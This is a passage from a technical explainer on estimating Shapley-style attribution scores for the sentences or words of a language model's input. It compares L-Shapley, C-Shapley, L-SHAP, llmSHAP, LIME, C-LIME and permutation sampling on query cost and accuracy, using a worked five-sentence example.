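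Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, propose two checks before trusting a proxy. They first compare both models' explanations on a sample of the task, and accept the proxy if its explanations predict the large model's behaviour at least 90% as accurately as the large model's own. Then, for each new input, they check that both models give the same answer, and use the large model if the answers differ. With explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that need many more queries than LOO, this reduced costs by up to 88.2%. The small model in the bridge example would pass the second check, so only the first could reject it, and only if enough of the sampled questions needed arithmetic. Liu and colleagues expect weaker agreement on tasks that require difficult reasoning.

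As a compromise, *AttriBoT* uses the proxy to select the most promising units and the large model to score only those. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those that stood out in the 70-billion model's scores. However, the large model never scores a sentence that the proxy leaves out, so this method would still miss sentences 3 and 4.

### Speed and accuracy of the combined methods

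*AttriBoT* tested these methods separately and together, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the large models. The proxies ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The three datasets had about 1,000 questions each:

| Dataset | Material | Units | Average units per question | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A Wikipedia article | Sentences | 50.1 | 1,592 |
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles | Sentences | 41.2 | 1,249 |
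| QASPER | A research paper on language processing | Paragraphs | 38.2 | 4,116 |

To measure faithfulness, the researchers computed exact LOO scores with the large model and used a statistical outlier test to pick the important units, those with unusually high scores. They then used mean average precision to measure how near the top the approximate method ranked these units. For each important unit, this measure takes the share of important units among all those ranked at or above it, and then averages these shares. If there are two important units and the method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

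The fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than exact LOO, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. With equal computation, they generally recovered the important units better than attention weights, gradients or text similarity did. One exception was Qwen 72B, where attention weights did surprisingly well. ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that fits a linear model to random removals, needed far more computation to reach the same faithfulness. But the comparison favours *AttriBoT* because faithfulness here means agreement with LOO, which *AttriBoT* is designed to approximate.

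HotpotQA also has human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. When tested against these, a 300-fold speed-up lowered mean average precision by only 10% compared with exact LOO. But even perfect faithfulness to LOO doesn't help with redundant facts. Sentences 2 and 5 have exact LOO scores of zero, so a method can rank them last without becoming less faithful to LOO. To give them credit, a method has to query the model on at least one document that omits both.

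## Shapley values restricted to neighbouring units

A document of d units has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so no method can test every pair with a linear number of queries. A method can instead test the pairs that seem most likely to interact, which in text are often close together. In the film review from earlier, "not" acts on "heartwarming", the next word, and on "entertaining", two words later. Chen and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. L-Shapley (L for local) averages over subsets of a fixed window around each unit, while C-Shapley (C for connected) uses only unbroken runs of text within the window.

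The assumption that units interact mostly with their neighbours has some support for words. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) relates the interactions between tokens in language models to syntax, idioms and the way a tokenizer splits words, which mostly join nearby tokens. The assumption is riskier for whole sentences, because the same fact often appears at both the start and the end of a document.

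### L-Shapley: every subset of a small window

Chen and colleagues treat a text as a line of units, each linked to the next. The window W of unit i contains i and all units up to k steps away, which makes 2k + 1 units unless i is near an end. The L-Shapley score of order k is

scoreᵢ = (1/|W|) · Σ [ 1 / C(|W| − 1, |T| − 1) ] · [ v(T) − v(T without i) ],

where T runs over the subsets of W that contain i. This is the ordinary Shapley formula, applied as if the window were the whole document. No query includes any text from outside the window.

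When k = 1 and unit i has a neighbour on each side, the formula takes a weighted average of the effects of adding i to nothing, to the left neighbour, to the right neighbour and to both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, respectively.

A window of 2k + 1 units has 2²ᵏ⁺¹ subsets. When the window moves one unit to the right, only the half that contain the newly included unit require new queries. Each step therefore adds 2²ᵏ = 4ᵏ queries, and a text of d units needs about 4ᵏ · d in total. This number grows linearly with the length of the text, but quadruples each time the window is widened by one unit on each side.

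### C-Shapley: unbroken runs only

Many of the subsets in a wide window are odd pieces of text. To score "not", L-Shapley may query the model on "It not heartwarming", which the model is unlikely to have met in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding "not" to "heartwarming" alone would have nearly the same effect. C-Shapley therefore keeps only the runs U that contain i and have no gaps:

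scoreᵢ = Σ [ 2 / (|U| · (|U| + 1) · (|U| + 2)) ] · [ v(U) − v(U without i) ].

The weights, like those of the Shapley value, come from random orders. Suppose the units arrive one at a time in random order. When i arrives, the unbroken run of arrived units around it is U if the other members of U came before i and the two units just beyond the ends of U come after. The first bracket is the probability of this event.

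A run that touches the start or end of a text has only one neighbouring unit, so the probability rises to 1/(|U| · (|U| + 1)). The paper's definition uses the same weights everywhere and drops the runs that reach outside the window without giving their weight to the others. For k = 1 and a unit in the middle of the text, the weights are 1/3, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/30, which sum to 8/15. A sentence that always adds 1 would therefore score 8/15 there and 5/12 at either end. Dividing by the sum of the weights would keep the sentences at the ends from looking less important than they are.

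A run around i can start in k + 1 places and end in k + 1 places, so there are (k + 1)² runs with two values each. This gives a cost of order k²d. Many of the values recur for neighbouring units, and a program that stores them needs about (k + 1)² queries per unit:

| k | Units in the window | L-Shapley, queries per unit | C-Shapley, queries per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 9 |
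| 3 | 7 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 1,024 | 36 |

For k = 1, both methods query the same pieces of text and differ only in the weights. Chen and colleagues also have a version of C-Shapley that uses fewer queries. It queries each run of up to k consecutive units, about kd in total, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results.

C-Shapley needs fewer queries than L-Shapley but is less accurate when distant units interact. If the window covers the whole document, L-Shapley gives the exact Shapley values, which are (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2) for the five sentences about the Corrie Bridge. C-Shapley gives (1, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 3), even with the right weights at the ends. The error arises because a run that contains sentences 2 and 5 must also contain 3 and 4. In a random order, sentence 5 comes before sentence 2 half the time, but sentences 3, 4 and 5 all come before sentence 2 only a quarter of the time.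 C-Shapley therefore takes only a quarter off sentence 2's value of 4 for its redundancy with sentence 5, instead of half.

C-Shapley is exact for the Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977 for games whose players can cooperate only along the links of a graph. It equals the Shapley value when the window covers the whole text and the value of any separated pieces is the sum of their individual values. Sentences 2 and 5 break the second condition because they are redundant.

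### What the error bounds assume

Chen and colleagues prove that both scores are close to the exact Shapley values if distant text is nearly independent of the unit being scored. They treat the words of an input as random draws and measure the dependence between two variables X and Z by the absolute mutual information,

Iₐ(X; Z) = E | log [ P(X, Z) / (P(X) · P(Z)) ] |,

which is zero if X and Z are independent. For L-Shapley, the window must contain a group of units, including i, that shields i from the rest of the text. Once we know any selection of the other units in the group, i and the text outside it must have a dependence of at most ε. This has to hold whether or not we also know the model's output. The expected error is then at most 4ε.

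C-Shapley also requires i to be nearly independent of all text that does not touch its run, given the rest of the run. The bound for C-Shapley is 6ε. If ε is 0.05 nats, the bounds are 0.2 for L-Shapley and 0.3 for C-Shapley.

The proof for L-Shapley uses the fact that shuffling the whole text also puts the window's units in random order among themselves, so the weights in the window formula are exact. The only error comes from leaving out the distant text when computing the contribution of i. This changes the contribution by the difference between two log ratios, one computed with the model's output known and one without. Each log ratio averages at most ε in size, so the error averages at most 2ε. The proof adds another 2ε to the bound for windows larger than the group that does the shielding.

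These assumptions are strong. The selection of known units can be empty, so unit i has to be nearly independent of distant text even when we know nothing else about the document. Two sentences in the same article are rarely that independent, if only because they share a topic. In the bridge example, sentence 2 nearly determines the year in sentence 5, so ε is large and the guarantee is useless.

The bounds also concern the average error over many inputs, and the error on a single document can be much larger. The theory defines v through the probability of the output given the remaining words, but in their experiments Chen and colleagues replace the removed words with padding, which only approximates that probability.

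They tested both methods on three text classifiers with a budget of 4d queries, which was enough for L-Shapley with k = 1 and for the regression version of C-Shapley with all runs of up to four words. On 1,000 test texts per dataset, they masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both methods beat LIME, Kernel SHAP and random sampling of orders on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a wide margin and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because that classifier relied on longer phrases.

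The film-review result may be partly due to the classifier, a small network whose filters cover three words at a time, like the L-Shapley window. A large language model can relate a word to any earlier word in its input.

### L-SHAP: the same window inside the full document

Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted L-Shapley to language models as part of MExGen, their framework for multi-level explanations, and call their version L-SHAP. IBM has released it as open-source code, and IBM's *API reference* lists it as one of the toolkit's two MExGen explainers. The window has radius M, and a second setting, K, limits how many neighbours of the scored unit can be missing at once. The score of unit i is

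scoreᵢ = 1/(K + 1) · Σ [ 1 / C(m, |A|) ] · [ v(N without A) − v(N without A and i) ],

where m is the number of neighbours in the window, N is the set of all units, and A runs over the sets of up to K neighbours. In words, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Remove a set of neighbours from the full document and measure how much the value drops when i goes too.
2. Average these drops over all sets of the same size.
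3. Average the results over the sizes from 0 to K.

When M = 1, sentence 1 has only one neighbour, so it has no neighbour sets of size two. The formula still divides by K + 1 = 3, which would give the sentence a score of 2/3 even though removing it always lowers the value function by 1. The L-SHAP scores below instead use the number of set sizes that exist for each sentence as the divisor.

The formula looks like a small variation on L-Shapley, but the two methods query the model on very different documents. L-Shapley keeps only text from the window, while L-SHAP keeps everything outside it. With a radius of 1, and K = 2 for L-SHAP, the five sentences get these scores:

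| Sentence | Window | L-Shapley | L-SHAP | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Both methods split the value of the adjacent pair correctly, which leave-one-out does not. They make opposite errors on sentences 2 and 5, which are three steps apart. L-Shapley leaves sentence 5 out of every query that scores sentence 2, so sentence 2 gets full credit for the year, and so does sentence 5. L-SHAP keeps sentence 5 in all of those queries, so sentence 2 gets no credit for the year.

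The errors are reversed for distant sentences that are jointly necessary. If sentences 3 and 4 were at opposite ends of a long document, L-Shapley would give each a score of 0 and L-SHAP would give each a score of 3. A sentence with an L-SHAP score of zero may therefore still matter if there is a copy elsewhere in the document, as with leave-one-out.

The average of the two columns is (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2), the exact Shapley values. The average is exact for any value function in which no interaction involves more than two units, provided K is large enough to cover all the neighbours. Both methods then count half of the interaction for each pair inside the window. If a pair extends outside the window, one method counts none of its interaction and the other counts all of it, so the average is again half.

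The midpoint formula for 2-additive functions gives the same scores with only 2d + 2 queries, and is this average with a window of radius 0. The wider window helps when three neighbours interact. Suppose three consecutive sentences in the middle of a document are worth 3 together and nothing otherwise. The midpoint formula gives each of them 1.5, while the average with radius 1 gives 0.75, 1 and 0.75, which is closer to the exact score of 1 each. With radius 2, the average gives all three their exact scores.

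What each method keeps in the document also affects the length of its queries. Suppose a document has 100 sentences of 20 tokens each, the radius is 1, and each distinct query runs only once without key-value caching. Excluding the question and answer, L-Shapley's queries contain at most three sentences and total about 16,000 tokens if it deletes the missing text instead of padding it. L-SHAP makes the same number of queries on nearly complete documents, for a total of about 774,000 tokens. With a fixed window, L-Shapley's token count grows in proportion to the length of the text, while L-SHAP's grows with the square of that length. But a model may react strangely to three sentences out of context, so the shorter queries may be less informative about how it used the full document.

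### Counting the queries for L-SHAP

A program that stores its results needs each distinct perturbation only once. For M = 1 and K = 2, L-SHAP removes:

- each single unit, which takes d queries;
- each pair of adjacent units, d − 1 queries;
- each pair with one unit between them, d − 2 queries;
- each run of three units, d − 2 queries.

The total is 4d − 5 perturbations for d units, plus one query for the full document. For 100 units that is 395 perturbations, about four times as many as leave-one-out. They include only 197 of the 4,950 possible pairs of units.

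For M = 2 and K = 2, the same kind of count gives d single units, 4d − 10 pairs up to four steps apart, and 4d − 12 groups of three, for a total of 9d − 22. For 100 units, this is 878 perturbations, compared with 1,551 for the same window without the limit K.

The limit saves queries but changes the scores. With M = 2, a middle unit has four neighbours, and the Shapley formula would give equal weight to removing none, one, two, three or all four. With K = 2, only the first three cases remain, which are those with the most neighbours present, so the scores shift towards leave-one-out. For the five sentences, they become (1, 0, 2.25, 2, 0). The wider window needs 23 perturbations instead of 15 and makes the scores of sentences 3 and 4 worse. These two sentences have the same role in v, but sentence 4 scores lower because it is near the end and has only three neighbours.

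M = 3 is the smallest value that puts sentences 2 and 5 in the same window, but if K stays at 2, they still score only 1 and 1.33 instead of 2 each. L-Shapley with a radius of 3 gets all five scores right, but it takes all 32 queries because the window covers so much of the document. If the copy were ten sentences away, L-Shapley would need about a million queries per sentence to include it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used L-SHAP with M = 2 and K = 2 for their two smallest models. For the larger models, where each query takes more compute, they scored sentences by leave-one-out and applied L-SHAP only after splitting the top sentences into phrases or words, with M = 1 and K = 2. Neighbouring phrases or words are more likely to depend on each other than neighbouring sentences are. But leave-one-out chooses which sentences to split, so a sentence whose fact appears twice may never be split.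 In their faithfulness tests, L-SHAP did slightly better than leave-one-out on most combinations of model and dataset.

### llmSHAP: sliding the window and handling random answers

L-SHAP centres a window on each unit. Naudot and colleagues instead slide a window of w consecutive units along the input, one unit at a time. At each position, they keep the text outside the window in place and compute exact Shapley values for the units inside. A unit's final score is its average Shapley value over all windows that contain it. The method is equivalent to leave-one-out when w = 1 and to the full Shapley calculation when w = d.

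A window of w units has d − w + 1 possible positions in an input of d units, with 2ʷ subsets to query at each position. For ten units and w = 3, this makes 64 queries, or 36 if the program reuses answers from one window to the next. The full Shapley calculation needs 1,024.

With w = 3, the five sentences score (1, 0, 2, 1.5, 0). Sentence 3 belongs to three windows. In the first, which covers sentences 1 to 3, sentence 4 always stays in the document, so sentence 3 gets the full 3. In the other two, which contain both sentences, it gets 1.5 each time, for an average of 2. Sentence 4 belongs only to those two windows and gets 1.5. Sentences 3 and 4 have identical roles but again get different scores, which violates symmetry.

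Naudot and colleagues compare four variants on three of the Shapley axioms:

| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| All sets, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Single removal (leave-one-out) | No | Yes | Yes |

Their four-unit counterexample for the sliding window contains a slip. They compute each window's scores as if the text outside it were missing, although the algorithm keeps that text. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0), but with the outside text kept, the scores are (1, 1, 0.75, 0.5). The conclusion still holds, because the corrected scores sum to 3.25 instead of 2, and the first and third units get different scores despite having the same role.

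Some of the entries marked "Yes" are weaker guarantees than they appear when the model samples its answers at random. The null-player axiom guarantees a unit a score of zero only if all its measured effects are exactly zero. A sentence that the model ignores will still appear to have small effects, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws. Storing the answers doesn't remove this noise, and the scores will be different if the user clears the stored answers and runs the explanation again.

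Averaging several answers per set reduces the noise but multiplies the number of queries. Averaging four answers per set halves the typical error. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging still doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new answers each time a set recurs.

A window also averages out some noise, because its scores combine more queries. Suppose every value has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A leave-one-out score is the difference of two values, so its noise is √2σ ≈ 1.41σ. An L-SHAP score with M = 1 and K = 2 is a weighted average of four such differences, and its noise is about 0.75σ for a unit in the middle. Leave-one-out would need about four answers per set to match this, and would then lose its savings in queries.

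In tests on lists of symptoms, Naudot and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0.2, which allows some randomness, and used embedding similarity to measure how close each answer was to the original. They compared each variant's scores with those of the full calculation without stored answers. The version with stored answers agreed most consistently with that calculation. Leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated considerably with the number of symptoms, and the sliding window with w = 3 was in between.

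The reference scores were noisy, so these comparisons mix approximation error with randomness. Running times for leave-one-out and the sliding window grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms, unlike those of the full versions. These timings come from two runs per number of symptoms, and even the sliding window's time dropped slightly towards the end. The paper attributes this drop to network delays and answers of different lengths.

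Relying on neighbours is also odd for a list of symptoms. Fever and a rash may matter only in combination, but whether a window of three contains both depends on the order in which they were written. Removing units at random avoids this dependence and gives any two units, such as sentences 2 and 5, some chance of being removed together.

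## Fitting a linear model to a limited number of perturbations

When a program removes units (here, sentences) at random, few of its queries differ by exactly one sentence, so it can't compute scores by subtraction. It can instead fit a linear regression to the values measured for documents with different sentences missing. The regression gives each sentence a score so that the scores of the remaining sentences, plus a constant, add up as closely as possible to the measured values.

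### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced this approach for classifiers and called it LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It works in five steps:

1. Write each perturbation as a binary vector z, with zᵢ = 1 if unit i is kept and 0 if it is missing. The bridge document without sentences 2 and 5 is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).
2. Draw n such vectors at random, run the model on each and record the value v(z).
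3. Give each vector a weight π(z), which is smaller the more units are missing.
4. Find the intercept w₀ and the coefficients wᵢ that minimise Σ π(z) · [ v(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ ]² + λ · R(w), where the first sum runs over the n perturbations.
5. Use wᵢ as the score of unit i.

R is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets its strength. The original method also limits the explanation to a fixed number of words, which it selects before the final fit.

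Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard implementation for text. It draws the number of words to remove uniformly from 1 to d, then picks the words at random. Its units are distinct words, so if "good" occurs ten times, all ten disappear together. By default, it makes 5,000 queries and gives a text the weight

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²) ),

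where t is the share of words removed and ν, the kernel width, is 0.25. A text with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters missing has a weight of 0.14. The Captum library also offers LIME for language models, and Miglani and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP as a special case of it with settings that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

If the units don't interact, the coefficients are their separate effects. Otherwise, the coefficients depend on which perturbations the program uses and how it weights them. For example, the program could use all 32 versions of the five-sentence document, with equal weights. Sentence 5 is missing from half of the versions, whether or not sentence 2 is present, so sentence 2 adds 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, and its coefficient is 2. The five coefficients are (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2), the same as the Shapley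 values. This fit gives the Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two units. If three sentences were worth 3 only in combination, each would get a coefficient of 0.75 instead of its Shapley value of 1.

Mardaoui and Garreau derive what LIME returns for simple models when the number of samples is large. One of their example models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a very wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a score of about 0.7 and the other two words 0.2 each. The Shapley values are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With a narrower kernel, the scores can change considerably. In another of their tests, the word "came" had a negative score at a kernel width of 0.1 and a positive one at widths above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

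### How many queries a fit needs

With an intercept, the linear model has d + 1 unknowns. Each query supplies one equation, so fewer than d + 1 different queries leave infinitely many solutions that fit the data equally well. The same limit appears in the solution formula. Without a penalty, the best coefficients are

(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy,

where each row of Z is a 1 followed by the vector z for one query, W holds the weights and y holds the values. The matrix ZᵀWZ has d + 1 rows and columns, but its rank can't exceed the number of queries. With too few queries it has no inverse.

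Suppose we query the full bridge document and then remove sentences 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, but never sentence 5. Every query contains sentence 5, so we could raise its coefficient by 100 and lower the intercept by 100 without changing any fitted value, which means the data don't determine its score. Similarly, if sentences 3 and 4 always disappeared together, the data would determine only the sum of their scores, however many queries we made.

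A dense fit, in which each of the d units may have a nonzero score, needs at least d + 1 different queries, including the original document. With fewer, a penalty can select one of the possible solutions, but the choice then comes from the penalty rather than the model's behaviour. The assumption that only a few units matter can justify that choice and allow a fit with fewer than d queries.

Leave-one-out uses exactly as many queries as the linear model has parameters. A linear fit to those queries therefore reproduces every value and returns the leave-one-out scores, leaving no errors that could show noise or interactions. Additional queries make such errors visible and let the fit average over them.

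It's harder to say how many more samples we need. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the sample size they prove sufficient contains the factor d⁹ · e^(10/ν²). At the default width ν, the exponential alone is about 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee has no practical use. In their experiments with reviews of around 30 distinct words, 5,000 samples were enough for the coefficients to match the theory well.

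### C-LIME: fewer queries and small removals

Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted LIME to models that are expensive to run. Their version, C-LIME, adds constraints to the sampling and changes the fit:

- The number of perturbations n is 5 or 10 times d, instead of a fixed number in the thousands.
- No perturbation removes more than K units, where K is 2 or 3.
- Each number of removed units, from 0 to K, has the same total weight, which the perturbations of that size share equally.
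- There is no penalty, so every unit gets a score and a place in the ranking.

For their two smallest models, they used n = 10d and K = 3, except when scoring sentences on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, where they used K = 2. For larger models, they used C-LIME only for phrases or words, as they did with L-SHAP, and set K = 2 with about 5 perturbations per unit.

The formula in the paper has no intercept, although an earlier version by Monteiro Paes and colleagues mentions a possible one. Without an intercept, the linear model must predict zero for an empty document. This is harmless if the values measure the gain over an empty document, as in the bridge example. But if they are raw log probabilities, a prediction of zero means that the language model is certain of its answer without any text. A fit to all removals of up to two sentences would then give sentences 1, 2 and 5 negative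 scores, although none of them makes "1932" less likely. The ranking would stay the same, because the missing intercept shifts all five scores equally.

### The case for staying close to the original

K is small mainly because the explanation concerns the model's behaviour on the original document. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer to use their limited queries on documents similar to it, and they cite evidence from Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, that this improves the scores.

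*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* warned in 2019 that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. In *GLIME*, Tan and colleagues investigated why LIME's explanations change from run to run. They divided 100 ImageNet photographs into regions, which served as the units, and ran LIME on each photograph with ten random seeds. They then compared the 20 highest-scoring regions from different runs using the Jaccard index, the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At the default kernel width for images, also 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, which means that two lists shared only about 11 of their 20 regions.

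The kernel for images gives far less weight to samples with many missing parts than the one for text does. In an image with 20 regions, a random sample typically lacks ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample with one missing region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, but only about one sample in 50,000 has at most one region missing. The weighted squared errors are therefore tiny compared with the penalty, which pushes every coefficient towards zero. In these experiments, the weights were the main cause of LIME's instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected them to make it fairly robust to sampling noise.

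*GLIME* includes a version of LIME that draws nearby inputs more often and weights all samples equally. Its scores converge to LIME's as the number of samples grows, and they were stable after 200 to 400 samples. The paper also claims that this version converges exponentially faster, but its theorems only give a sample size that is sufficient for each method and do not prove that LIME needs the larger one.

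Part of the measured stability also looks meaningless. By the paper's formula, each region has about a one in nine million chance of being missing from a sample at a width of 0.25. For an image with 50 regions, a thousand samples would almost certainly all be the unchanged image, so different seeds would give the same result without testing stability. The wider settings are more informative. With 1,024 samples, the Jaccard index was 0.77 at a width of 0.5, where about 2% of regions are missing, and 0.66 at a width of 5, where about half are.

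This supports keeping perturbations close to the original, but the case for language models is weaker than the citation suggests. Most of Tan and colleagues' evidence comes from images, although they also found their version steadier than LIME on 100 IMDb film reviews. A better reason to stay close is that the model may handle a document with half its sentences missing quite differently from the original. Vanishing weights are not a reason to avoid such documents, because the standard text kernel gives them a weight of 0.50.

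### C-LIME on the five sentences

With K = 2, there are 16 possible inputs: the full document, five with one sentence missing and ten with two missing. The full document has a weight of 1, each single removal 1/5 and each pair 1/10. Fitting a linear model with an intercept to all 16 values gives:

| Sentence | LOO | C-LIME, K = 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.77 | 2 |
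| 3 | 3 | 2.37 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.37 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 7.25 | 8 |

The scores of the four interacting sentences lie between the other two columns. Sentence 2 is removed once alone and in four pairs, with a total weight of 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6. Only the pair that also removes sentence 5 shows the drop of 4 caused by their redundancy. That pair has a weight of 0.1, one sixth of the total, which suggests a score of 4/6, or about 0.67. The exact fit gives 0.77, mostly because it also has to account for the interaction between sentences 3 and 4. The Shapley value weights the drop by one half instead of one sixth.

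Removing sentences 3 and 4 together causes a drop of 3, the same as removing either one alone. The joint removal therefore pulls their scores below 3, but again with only about a sixth of the weight. Sentence 1 gets 0.97 instead of 1 because a linear model can't reproduce the two interactions, and some of the resulting error affects its score.

For the document without sentences 2 and 5, the fitted model predicts 6.48, but the true value is 4. Without sentences 3 and 4, it predicts 3.28, but the true value is 5. These are its two largest errors, and the removed pairs are exactly the ones that interact. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the linear model fits the sampled values, and a list of the worst-fitting perturbations would be easy to add.

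Raising K moves the scores from leave-one-out to the Shapley values:

| K | Inputs | Scores for sentences 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | (1, 0, 3, 3, 0) |
| 2 | 16 | (0.97, 0.77, 2.37, 2.37, 0.77) |
| 3 | 26 | (0.95, 1.45, 1.83, 1.83, 1.45) |
| 4 | 31 | (0.95, 1.95, 1.45, 1.45, 1.95) |
| 5 | 32 | (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2) |

### What happens in longer documents

The five-sentence example flatters C-LIME, because 16 inputs include every pair. If K = 2, each query removes at most one of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs in a longer document, so 10d queries can cover at most a share of

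10d / [ d(d − 1)/2 ] = 20/(d − 1).

With more than 41 units, this share is less than half, so most redundant pairs are never removed together in a query unless the program favours neighbours, as L-SHAP does. With 5d queries, the share is half as large.

Missing pairs are only part of the problem. Even if the program queried every pair, each sentence would have d − 1 possible partners, and its one redundant partner would account for a shrinking part of the weight. For K = 2 that part is 2/(3(d − 1)), which is the sixth from the example when d = 5. The table shows the score for each of two redundant sentences worth 4, with no other interactions in the document:

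| Units, d | Pairs | Largest share of pairs covered by 10d queries | Score if all pairs are queried | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | all | 0.68 | 2 |
| 20 | 190 | all | 0.14 | 2 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 41% | 0.05 | 2 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 20% | 0.03 | 2 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 4% | 0.005 | 2 |

At 100 units, C-LIME therefore handles redundancy almost the same way as leave-one-out, even with unlimited queries. Setting K to 3 helps a little. A query that removes three units removes three pairs at once, so the upper limit on coverage rises to 60/(d − 1), or 61% for 100 units. But even if every removal of up to three units were included, the two redundant sentences would still score only about 0.05 each.

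The same problem affects joint necessity. If the bridge sentences were part of a 100-sentence document, sentences 3 and 4 would each score close to 3 under C-LIME. L-SHAP with a radius of 1 always tests neighbours together, so it gives them 1.5 each. It also needs only 395 perturbations instead of 1,000. C-LIME treats all pairs alike, which helps only if the program happens to draw the right distant pair.

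### Noise and the choice of K

The random seed determines whether the program draws the right pair. Suppose the program queries the full 100-sentence document, removes each sentence once and spends its other 899 queries on random pairs. It has an 18% chance of removing a given redundant pair together. If it does, and the sampled pairs share their weight equally, the two sentences score about 0.15 each. Otherwise they score about zero. A user who repeats the explanation may therefore get different scores, although the model's answers haven't changed. Fixing the seed would produce the same scores each time but wouldn't make them more accurate.

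If the model samples its answers at random, each value also has its own noise, again with standard deviation σ. Noise in the full document's value shifts all leave-one-out scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking, which leaves noise of σ in each score. In the design with 899 pairs, C-LIME reduces this to about 0.4σ, but removing each sentence alone ten times would use about the same number of queries and reduce it to 0.3σ. C-LIME does slightly worse because it weights each perturbation size equally, so the one query that removes a sentence alone gets a third of that sentence's weight. Weighting all queries equally would reduce the noise to about 0.2σ but give less weight to the perturbations closest to the original.

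Larger removals use noisy queries more efficiently, since each query gives information about many units. They also reveal interactions between distant units. When LIME draws the number of removed units uniformly, about a third of its samples lack both units of any given pair, regardless of the document's length or the units' positions. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, LIME with the default kernel and enough samples would give each of two redundant sentences worth 4 a score of about 1.5 in a long document, compared with 0.03 for C-LIME with K = 2 and 100 units.

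The drawback of larger removals is that the scores also include the model's reactions to documents that have lost much of their text, such as refusing to answer or falling back on its training. A small K avoids most of this and suits a user who wants to know what a minor edit would change. A user looking for every sentence that could have produced the answer needs larger removals, and K has to grow with the document to capture interactions to the same extent. Adding the units one at a time in random order involves even larger removals, because it passes through documents of every size from empty to full.

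## Estimating Shapley values from random orderings

Permutation sampling starts with an empty document and adds the units one at a time in a random order. Each unit gets credit for the change in value when it is added. The program repeats this with new orderings and averages each unit's credits. The ordering determines only when a unit is added, not its position in the text.

The Shapley value is the average credit over all d! orderings, so averaging over a random sample of them gives an unbiased estimate. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace this method to 1960, when Mann and Shapley used it to measure voting power in the US electoral college.

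Suppose the five sentences arrive in the order 3, 5, 1, 2, 4:

| Sentence added | Document so far | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | all five | 8 | 3 |

For sentences 1 to 5, the credits are (1, 0, 0, 3, 4). They sum to 8, the total effect. The credits sum to the total effect in any ordering, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only v(N) − v(∅). A unit that never changes v gets zero in every ordering. Symmetry holds only on average over orderings. Sentences 3 and 4 have the same role, but in this ordering sentence 3 gets 0 and sentence 4 gets 3.

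All orderings share the empty and the full document, so each one adds at most d − 1 new queries. For m orderings the total is at most

2 + m(d − 1),

as Jansma (2026) notes in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, where the units are changes to a climate model. Ten orderings of 100 units take 992 queries, about the same as C-LIME with ten per unit.

Those 992 queries test far more pairs of sentences than C-LIME's do. In every ordering, whichever of two redundant sentences comes first gets the full credit of 4, however far apart they are in the document. Each therefore averages 2, while C-LIME with K = 2 gives them almost no credit in a document of 100 sentences.

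### An ordering and its reverse

The estimate is correct on average, but ten orderings leave a lot of noise. In each random ordering, sentence 2 gets a credit of either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its credit has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging ten orderings reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, and halving that takes forty orderings.

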